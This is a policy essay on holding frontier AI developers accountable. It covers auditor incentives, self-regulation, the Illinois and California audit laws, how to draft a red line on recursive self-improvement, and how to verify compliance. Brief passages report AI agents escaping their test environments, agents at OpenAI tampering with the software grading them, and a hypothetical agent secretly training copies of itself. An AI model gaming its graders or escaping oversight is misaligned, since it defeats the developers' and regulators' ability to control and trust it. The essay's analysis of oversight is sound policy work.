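Suppose an auditor has five AI developers as clients and makes $10 million a year in profit from each. If it writes a critical report on one of them, it loses that client's $10 million. If it writes a false report instead, it keeps all five clients unless a regulator rechecks its work, in which case it loses its licence and the full $50 million. If the regulator rechecks one report in five, lying also costs the auditor $10 million on average, so it has no financial reason to be honest.

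An auditor with *n* equally valuable clients will stay honest only if the chance of a recheck exceeds 1/*n*. This is a problem for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. If an auditor had two of them as clients, the regulator would have to recheck more than half its reports. But if the state assigned auditors and fixed their fees, a critical report would cost the auditor nothing, and occasional rechecks could be enough. Some would still be needed, because the developer could pay the auditor on the side.

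Gujarat has since adopted only some of the reform. In 2015 it introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state, and software now chooses the auditor. But 3ie reports that, as of 2019, officials were still reviewing the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. The experiment tested all the parts of the reform together, so its results don't show how well this partial version works.

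AI audits would be harder to recheck than pollution audits in some ways. Two technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, and the law sets the limit, but AI evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. However, a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Rechecks would also work well for plain facts, such as whether the company ran a required test before release.

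The auditor's access matters too. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. An AI auditor that sees only what a company has prepared for its visit has the same problem. Evaluators who worked inside the company all year, as Amodei proposes, would be much harder to mislead, but they might come to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite researchers who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that assignments could last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI, as long as the developer didn't control their renewal.

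### Industries that inspect themselves

An industry can also oversee itself. American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to commit to codes of practice on pollution and safety. In its first decade, the programme relied on peer pressure and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

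*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions from members of a chemical industry self-regulation programme with those from other chemical companies. It found that dirtier companies were more likely to join and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. This suggests that membership attracts companies with poor reputations and may relieve the pressure on them to change, although the study was not a randomised experiment and doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. The industry association later made outside certification compulsory.

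Defenders of self-regulation have a much better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects and rates each plant, using teams that include staff from other plants. It keeps the ratings confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly, but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can see which of their peers is letting the others down.

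Joseph Rees explains INPO's influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The companies were hostages in the sense that another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The industry's own insurer also took INPO's ratings into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, stood behind INPO and could shut a plant down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much that last power mattered. INPO had criticised its management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and its top executives soon left. The private inspectors' criticism had much more effect once the state had acted.

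An AI version of INPO would start without most of the conditions that made the original work. A catastrophe at one AI developer could bring down the rest, so their fates are partly linked. But they compete for the same customers and guard their methods, whereas nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. AI developers also have no insurer that covers the largest risks and no federal agency with a standing power to close them down.

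A strong public agency does not by itself make private auditors trustworthy, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated part of aircraft certification to manufacturers' own employees, and flying has become far safer over that time. From 2009, Boeing itself chose which of its employees acted for the agency. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing their noses down.

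A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that warning signs had existed for years. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, but the FAA did not. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of such employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress has since required the FAA to approve these employees individually.

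These employees had the access that outside auditors often lack, and the FAA had ample legal power. But the employees depended on Boeing for their careers, and the FAA depended on the employees for information. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's safety team would be in a similar position, even with broad legal powers.

### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way to use private expertise without letting companies set their own standards. Hadfield is the co-author of the argument for independent verification organisations, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Their proposal works as follows:

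1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by demonstrating that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, though each company can choose which one.
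4. The regulators compete for this business. They can write rules, monitor companies and penalise violations, and they can also build new tools. A regulator of banks, for example, might use machine learning to sample transactions automatically.
5. The government audits the regulators against the required outcome, and sets rules to protect competition and integrity.

Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies with that knowledge are not accountable to the public. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, a business sets objectives such as fairness and documents its progress, but it also decides what those objectives mean in practice. The White House accord has much the same weakness, since its auditors check whether controls work as the company intended.

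Some argue that nineteenth-century engineers could write private safety standards for steam boilers because nobody wanted boilers to explode. People disagree much more about what counts as a fair hiring algorithm, so elected governments should make that choice. Nearly everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, as they did boiler explosions, but people still disagree about how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth, and engineers can't settle that for them.

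The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. The hypothetical developer would gain $4 billion if its regulator let it release its model immediately instead of making it wait, so it could pay a lenient regulator an enormous fee and still come out ahead. The lenient regulator would also win more clients, as auditors in Gujarat did by selling cheap, favourable reports.

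As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark would have the government judge private regulators by results and refuse to license the bad ones. This should work reasonably well for bank fraud or car accidents, which happen often enough to measure. It works poorly for rare catastrophes, because nearly all models would cause none even under a lenient regulator. A government could not tell lenient and strict regulators apart until far too late.

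The government could instead judge private auditors on more frequent events, such as agents escaping their test environments or a second team finding dangerous capabilities the auditor missed. It would then need enough expertise to choose those measures and run the second tests, which brings back some of the technical deficit the proposal is meant to avoid.

Random assignment would stop companies from shopping for lenient regulators, but it would also end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark expect to drive innovation. The accuracy bonus paid to auditors in Gujarat suggests a compromise. The state could assign the regulators and let them compete for larger payments by finding problems that others miss. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every circumstance. It seems best suited to frequent, measurable harms, which customers, courts and insurers also already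 handle best.

### What the audit laws leave to developers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The act applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would cover the hypothetical developer, which has $40 billion.

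Such a developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier safety and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explaining each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general and publish a redacted copy. This is an advance on the accord, which does not promise the public such a report.

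The Act also gives a developer's own safety policy legal force. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses its thresholds. The hypothetical developer could write a framework that allowed release at a 0.3% risk, and an honest auditor would then have to find that it had complied. If the framework did require the delay, the developer could change it, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

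The developer might also break its own rules. Releasing the model early would gain its shareholders $4 billion, while the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. The Act gives victims no right to sue over violations, so only the attorney general can bring a case. Publicity could matter more than the fine, because a reliable audit would make a breach more likely to become public, and a smaller loss of reputation could then be enough to deter the developer. But an annual audit may come months after the release, when the harm has already happened.

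The audit's reliability is less certain because the developer picks the auditor. Banning fees that depend on the findings would not fix this, since a developer that disliked the findings could still hire a different auditor the next year.

Two California bills from 2025 focus on the auditors. Under the original text of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification would be voluntary, so the bill would create only a partial regulatory market. A developer could choose the most lenient certifier or none at all. The legal protection would also harm the public if the certifier had approved a dangerous model.

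The original version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. It would also limit their financial ties to the companies they audit and give people a way to report misconduct, but it would not itself require developers to hire an auditor. The table compares the Illinois Act and the original California texts with the reform that Duflo and colleagues tested.

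| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No | Not under this bill |
| Who picks the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer, from enrolled auditors |
| Who pays? | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer | The developer | The developer |
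| Who checks the auditor? | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | Apparently nobody routinely | The attorney general, who can revoke a licence | A state agency, which takes complaints |

None of the three has the combination that worked in Gujarat. Illinois requires the audit but leaves the developer with most of its influence over the auditor. The California texts would give the state some control over who may work as an auditor, but they don't provide for assigning auditors at random or routinely repeating their tests.

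Illinois could close much of the gap by building on its existing law. Its emergency management agency can already charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the Act. Legislators could extend that fee to pay for the audits, let the agency assign the auditors, and set aside part of the money for a second team to repeat some of the tests. Developers would still pay for the audits but would no longer choose the auditors.

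## Writing a red line that can be enforced

An honest auditor can only compare a developer's conduct with a standard, and in Illinois the developer writes much of that standard. When the standard is a red line, legislators write it. They must word it so that an inspector, a judge and the developer's engineers all interpret it the same way, which is harder than agreeing that something is dangerous.

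Most published red lines are statements of principle rather than draft laws. One influential list, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks among AI scientists. The statement names five dangers: AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their designers and regulators about any of these. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* builds on that list and adds examples about warfare, surveillance and children.

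### Five things a line can limit

A drafter needs finer categories than the campaign's uses and behaviours, because the evidence of a breach differs from one to the next.

| What the line limits | Example from the Beijing statement | Example from the Global Call | Where an inspector would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people use AI for | None; the nearest is help with designing weapons of mass destruction | Giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons | Orders, contracts and system designs |
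| What a system does | Taking actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Making users believe they are talking to a person | Logs of the system's actions |
| What a system is able to do | Being able to mislead designers or regulators consistently | Being able to copy itself without explicit human authorisation | Test results |
| How developers build systems | Letting AI create systems of similar or greater ability without human approval and assistance | Developing a system that people can't shut down at once if they lose control of it | Development records and shutdown drills |
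| What happens as a result | Cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses | Attacks that exploit new software flaws faster than defenders can patch them | Damage reports |

Several of these examples could fit in more than one row. The Beijing line on cyberattacks, for instance, concerns systems *able* to carry out attacks that cause serious losses, so it combines a capability with an outcome.

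The choice of category determines how early the state can act. A line on outcomes is easy to apply but comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. A line on capabilities lets an official act after training and before release, and a line on development can apply before the model exists. But acting early also restrains people who would never have hurt anyone. A model that can write a computer worm may never write one, and the same skill may help a hospital find security holes in its own network.

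Small differences in wording can therefore matter a great deal. Under the Beijing statement, a system should not *take actions* that unduly increase its power, and should not even *be able* to copy itself. A system that had never tried to copy itself would still breach the red line on copying if a test showed that it could.

### Three tests of a good line

*AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI, proposes three tests for a red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable. It should be obviously unacceptable, meaning that a breach does severe harm and violates widely shared norms. The line should also apply the same way across contexts, countries and times.

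Russell and his co-authors concede that some of their own examples fail. "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" fails the test of clarity because what counts as useful advice depends on who is asking. An explanation of how to grow bacteria might help a student pass an exam, add nothing to what a trained microbiologist knows, and give someone planning an attack the one step they were missing. Red lines against defamation and discrimination fail the test of universality because countries define both differently.

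A ban on AI that improves itself has trouble with the second test. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones, and many customers like the results. Most people would probably object to an AI system that redesigned itself in secret, but not to one that fixed a bug in its training software while an engineer watched, so the red line has to separate the two.

The ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons does well on all three tests, but it demands little of an AI company because governments control the weapons. According to the article, a useful line should also be hard enough to comply with that developers have to improve their safety engineering rather than just filter the model's answers. Lines that everybody accepts immediately may not lead to much improvement.

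Drafting helps most with the *clarity* test. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends drawing one boundary around conduct that is definitely acceptable and another around conduct that is definitely unacceptable. Drafters then work through the cases between them until little doubt remains.

The essay applies this to the Beijing red line on power. It suggests replacing "unduly increase its power" with taking an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. This is more precise, but it would also prohibit an agent from renting extra computing power at its user's request. Adding "without the user's permission" would exempt that agent, but also one whose user had carelessly permitted everything. The drafter can use each case to find another word to fix. According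 to the essay, copying is easier to write a red line for, since a system either has made a copy of itself or has not.

### Naming the harm and finding a stand-in for it

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, contains no red line, but its drafters had to solve most of the same problems.

They began with the harm. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of these causes:

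- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. These exclusions partly resolve the problem of weapons advice, because a model that repeats a textbook does not create the risk the law describes.

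The numbers are a political choice. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, put the threshold at more than 100 people. No calculation shows that a catastrophe begins at 51 victims rather than 50. Drafters still have to pick a number, because a phrase like "many victims" would leave each court to set its own threshold.

A law meant to prevent harm needs a proxy for the danger that can be observed beforehand, such as the size of a training run, a test score or a missing signature. A good proxy rises and falls with the danger, and a developer can't easily change it without changing the danger too. SB 53 includes further criteria for choosing one. The officials who review its definitions must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, how simple it is to determine whether it applies, and whether outsiders can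 verify the answer.

### What each trigger misses, and what it catches by mistake

*Training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, meets those criteria best. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, or 100 trillion trillion. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals aimed mainly at the federal government, recommends 10^25, a tenth of that. A developer has to plan and pay for a large training run, so it knows in advance whether it will cross the threshold.

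But compute measures effort, and better algorithms achieve the same result with less of it. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every *h* years, a trigger of *T* operations will stop catching an ability that takes *C* operations today after

*h* log₂(*C*/*T*)

years. Suppose that an ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations now and the requirement halves every year. California's trigger would miss new models with that ability after two years. Anthropic's lower trigger would last a little over five, but would cover many more harmless models in the meantime. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that the law might eventually need a threshold based on capability.

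Compute triggers have other gaps. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised model trained on genetic sequences could fall outside it even if it was good at designing viruses. The law counts the compute a developer uses to refine an existing model. But if a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, the law does not mention the compute behind the larger one. The small model could gain some of the larger one's skill and stay below the compute threshold.

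*Revenue* is a weak indicator of danger. Laws use revenue thresholds to spare small companies the cost of compliance. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised $2 billion but had no revenue would escape those duties, however capable its model. The duties would apply to a retailer with enough revenue that trained a large but harmless model, since the law counts revenue from any business. Anthropic's version partly fixes both problems by counting only revenue from AI and also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that only a few companies would meet these thresholds.

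*Measured capability* is the criterion most closely tied to the danger. A law could apply, for example, to any model that breaks into a certain share of the computers on a test network. It would cover a small model that is capable enough and exempt a large one that isn't, but it would also cover tools that defenders want. It would miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, and abilities that appear only when a user connects the model to other software. Developers dislike the timing, because they may spend billions on a model before they learn from testing which rules apply.

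Some definitions of capability cannot be tested. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Researchers can test for the first, though there would be some disagreement about which fields to count. Nobody can test the second by experiment, so an official would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The bill also restricts systems that show dangerous capabilities associated with superintelligence, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains, and those restrictions would probably matter more in practice than the ban.

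*Size of harm* is the trigger voters understand best. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Anthropic's June framework also listed automated research and development, on the ground that it could make the other three worse, but press accounts of the draft don't mention it.

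A threshold of this kind doesn't cover harm that comes in small pieces. If criminals used a model to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might well find 2,000 incidents instead of one. The threshold can also exclude warning signs. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model must generally report it only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An escape like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face might therefore go unreported if nobody was hurt and the agents hadn't deceived their developer.

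The size of a harm also doesn't indicate its likelihood. The invented developer's model has a 0.3% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, which is far above California's damage threshold. SB 53 doesn't give a percentage for a "material" risk, so it is unclear whether 0.3% qualifies. New York's RAISE bill was stricter while it was still a proposal, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. On an ordinary reading, neither 0.3% nor 10% is probable. Anthropic's draft requires an imminent risk, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which calls the draft's conditions narrow. An imminence test suits a bomb better than a model that may sit on a server for a year before causing harm.

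These faults differ enough that a law can use one trigger to make up for another's weaknesses. It can use compute to determine which developers have to run tests, since they know in advance how much they will use, and the test results to determine which models face restrictions. Officials can use the size of the harm to choose which abilities are worth testing for. EU law also lets officials designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk, as CSIS notes, so a model trained with unusually good algorithms would not escape the rules just because it used less compute.

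### Deciding who owes what

Once the trigger is set, the drafter must say whom the rule covers. SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about it, report critical incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. Only the larger developers must also write a safety framework and follow it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

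Revenue tiers make sense for paperwork but much less for a prohibition. If helping someone build a biological weapon is unacceptable whatever the benefit, it is also unacceptable from a company with $10 million in revenue. A revenue floor would also tempt a large developer to do its riskiest work through a small partner, although California's rule on affiliates would catch some of these arrangements.

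The duty can range from publishing a plan to stopping work. Its effect depends heavily on who has to prove what. The Beijing statement puts the burden on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems won't cross a line, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The essay on the OECD's site also puts the burden on developers, but says that those behind many current language models probably could not meet it. A law that imposed this burden would ban most frontier models until the science improved. Supporters might welcome a ban, but they should be explicit that the clause would impose one, because a legislator could vote for it believing that it only required better testing.

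If officials have to prove the danger instead, they will seldom do so in time, because the developer holds most of the evidence. A drafter can avoid both extremes by specifying what counts as proof. The law might require a developer to pass a list of published tests, keep certain records and obtain a named person's approval. Developers can already do all of this, and an inspector can check whether they have. But a model could pass every test and still be dangerous.

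Drafters also need to check what a duty forbids by accident. The Standard reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems. Unless the bill makes an exception, a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale could not retrain the model to remove it.

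### The objection that fixed lines age badly

Any number in an AI statute starts to go out of date as soon as it becomes law. Critics of red lines add that the ideas behind the numbers can become outdated too. In December 2025, 76 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society met in London to discuss red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants observed that AI systems had already begun to help improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary and provoke a dispute. An outdated line that stays in force may also burden models that have become ordinary and give the public a false sense that the law covers the dangerous ones.

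Supporters can answer that the prohibition and the measurement don't have to sit in the same document. The statute can fix what nobody may do, and officials can update the figures that decide when it applies. Existing texts give officials different amounts of freedom:

- Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.
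- Under Anthropic's framework, a federal agency would review at least once a year which developers the law covers, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overreach.
- Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the head of the new department would adjust the compute threshold annually.

California's method is the slowest and the hardest to abuse. The others are faster but give an official more power over an industry. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects to this power in Amodei's latest proposals for legislation. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). One compromise could let the agency tighten a figure quickly but temporarily, and require a vote to make the change permanent.

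Officials also need to know whether to raise or lower the threshold. SB 53 directs its reviewers to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of development, which suggests raising the threshold above 10^26 as developers train larger models. But if better algorithms give smaller models dangerous abilities, covering those models would require a lower threshold. The legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A statute that only tells officials to update the threshold leaves them to choose between tracking the frontier and covering smaller, dangerous models.

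Some red lines go out of date slowly because they don't depend on measuring AI. A rule that a person must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon will mean much the same in 20 years. The objection that red lines go out of date is strongest against those that rely on a technical proxy, which include most of the lines that would bind AI companies. It is a good reason to plan for revisions but a weaker reason to have no red line, since an unwritten standard also goes out of date, and the developer decides when to change it.

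### Turning a slogan into a clause

The Beijing statement and the Global Call both include a red line against AI that improves itself without human authorisation. The concern is that *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, could make people lose control before they have time to check the results.

The red line has to take into account that AI already does much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

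> **Draft 1.** No AI system may improve itself without human authorisation.

Almost every word of the draft clause causes problems. If "itself" means only the same model, the clause doesn't cover a model that builds its successor, which is the main danger. If it includes successors, every piece of code that Claude contributes to the next Claude needs authorisation. Engineers would have to approve a stream of small, mostly harmless changes, and would soon approve them without reading them. The draft also doesn't say who must authorise what, so a manager could write "improve our models" in January and claim that this authorised everything done for the rest of the year.

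The Beijing wording is better because it explicitly includes the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability and requires human *assistance* as well as approval. But a person could meet the assistance requirement by fixing one line of code. Some participants at the London meeting preferred to ban AI systems from updating their own trained parameters while in operation. An inspector could apply that rule, but it would not cover a company whose models design their successors through ordinary training runs.

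Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna announced a plan in September for a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary. The ban's effect would depend on how the law defines self-improving AI. A broad definition could make it a crime for Anthropic's engineers to use Claude to write training software, while a narrow one might not change what any company does today.

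A drafter might try to escape these problems with a number.

> **Draft 2.** No developer may let AI systems carry out more than half of its AI research and development.

This limit is less precise than it looks. Anthropic would be in breach if the law counted lines of code, but well within the limit if it counted leadership of projects. A company could also easily manipulate either figure, by appointing a person as nominal leader of each project or telling staff to write more routine code by hand. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so an inspector would need another way to check. Above all, the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory where AI writes 90% of the code and people examine each new model for months could be safer than one where AI writes 40% and nobody examines the models.

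Time is easier to measure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build more advanced ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that this rule exempts safety work.

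> **Draft 3.** A developer may not use a new frontier model for research on more capable models until 60 days after its training ends. Safety research is exempt.

This draft lets Claude keep writing code, since the previous model can keep working while people study the new one. If each generation needs the one before it, a wait of *d* days also caps the number of generations in a year at about 365/*d*, or 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. The cap hardly matters while people need months to build a new model. It would start to limit development if AI cut that time to weeks, when the danger would be greatest.

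Reuters observed that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. This may be hypocrisy, but a company that feared falling behind rivals that did not wait would also behave this way.

Draft 3 still has gaps. A developer could use a model before its training has ended, or keep training a model indefinitely. The exemption is also too wide, because teaching a model to follow instructions makes it more useful as well as safer. The draft has also dropped the original idea, since after 60 days an AI system could start training its own successor without anyone's permission.

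The next version restores human authorisation but applies it to frontier training runs, which are large, expensive and fairly rare. An executive can properly consider a few dozen runs a year, but not thousands of code changes.

> **Draft 4.**
>
> 1. No company may use more than 10^25 operations to train or modify a model unless a named officer has first approved the purpose, the computing budget and the end date in writing. An AI system may not give this approval.
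> 2. When a model passes 10^25 operations, the company must notify the agency and preserve a copy. For the next 60 days, it may not use that model, or any later version of it, to design, write or run experiments for a different model.
> 3. During those 60 days, the company may test the model and repair its faults.
> 4. If an AI system starts a training run of any size without permission, or exceeds an approved budget, the company must stop the run and tell the agency within 72 hours.
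> 5. The agency must review the 10^25 threshold every year. It may apply this section to a smaller model that matches a covered one on published tests of AI research. Only the legislature may shorten the 60-day period or remove the need for approval.

For example, a company acts lawfully if its model writes 80% of the code for a training run that an officer has approved. If an agent fixing a bug finds spare computers and begins to train a copy of itself, the company must stop the run and report it, even if the run is tiny. If that run passes 10^25 operations, the company has crossed the red line in paragraph 1, even if nobody there knew. A developer can't avoid the waiting period by leaving a model unfinished, because the period starts when the model reaches a certain size. The exemption covers repairing a model but not using it to build another.

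A grey area remains. Agents with general permission to run small experiments could launch thousands of them and combine the results into one strong model. A court would have to decide whether that was a single act of training. Models can also become more capable without any training, for example if an agent writes better tools for itself, and paragraph 1 would not cover this. If developers moved to models that learn continuously, a training run would no longer have a clear beginning or end. The London participants' proposed ban on such learning would keep training runs distinct, but it would also forbid a feature that many users might want.

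An officer might also sign whatever an AI system put in front of him. The London participants raised this "rubber-stamping" problem about military AI, where an inspector can rarely tell if a person has exercised judgment. Draft 4 reduces the problem by letting an inspector compare the budget the officer approved with the computing power the company used, but doesn't solve it, because the inspector still can't see what the officer was thinking.

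Even a perfect version would protect people only from AI that acts without permission. A reckless executive could still approve a dangerous run. The slogan would allow this too, since it requires only that a human authorise the improvement. Representative Casar, responding to Amodei, says Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. His bill would also require companies to get government authorisation before developing the most advanced models. Draft 4 could do something similar if paragraph 1 required the agency's approval instead of the officer's. The clause would then be a licensing system, and the agency would need to understand the run well enough to refuse it.

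## Finding out whether a line has been crossed

A red line restrains a developer only if somebody else can find out when the developer crosses it. Most of the evidence is inside the company, which has little reason to volunteer anything that might delay a release. A regulator can read training records, test the model before release, place evaluators inside the company, require reports when something goes wrong, and protect employees who come forward. Any of these measures can fail without the regulator noticing, so it also needs to know how to recognize a failure.

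### Records from training

Training records are the earliest evidence and usually the cheapest. They show how much computing power each run used, who approved it, and which tests the company ran. If the law limits computing power, these records alone may show whether a developer exceeded the limit. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. A run that large leaves traces in electricity bills and the chip owner's accounts, so an inspector can check the developer's log against records kept by others.

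The clearest sign of a false or incomplete log is missing hours. If a developer's chips ran for 100 million hours in a quarter and its records account for only 90 million, the other 10 million would be enough for an undeclared run above the threshold. The cause may just be careless bookkeeping, but the inspector knows which hours to ask about. The logs also need protection from the models, since the agents that escaped at OpenAI in July tried to tamper with the software grading them.

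Developers need most of these records for their own work, so keeping them adds little burden. Handing them over is riskier, because they describe methods that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. An inspector could reduce that risk by reading the logs on the company's premises, but would learn little about what the finished model can do, even from a perfect log.

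### Government tests before release

Somebody has to test a model to learn whether it can break into a bank. The main federal arrangement for such testing in the United States is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough for the government to review. Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

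The Congressional Research Service points out that this leaves gaps if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. The criteria do look narrow, since they concern cyber capabilities, and a model good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not meet them. Earlier testing agreements gave NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public results.

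The review is also less voluntary than it sounds, because a developer that declined it would have had reason to worry about how the administration would respond. In the same month as the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The White House finished the details of the review by the beginning of August but had not published them in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say who took part, although Altman has said that OpenAI submitted Astra. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a review found nothing, found a danger and got it fixed, or never happened.

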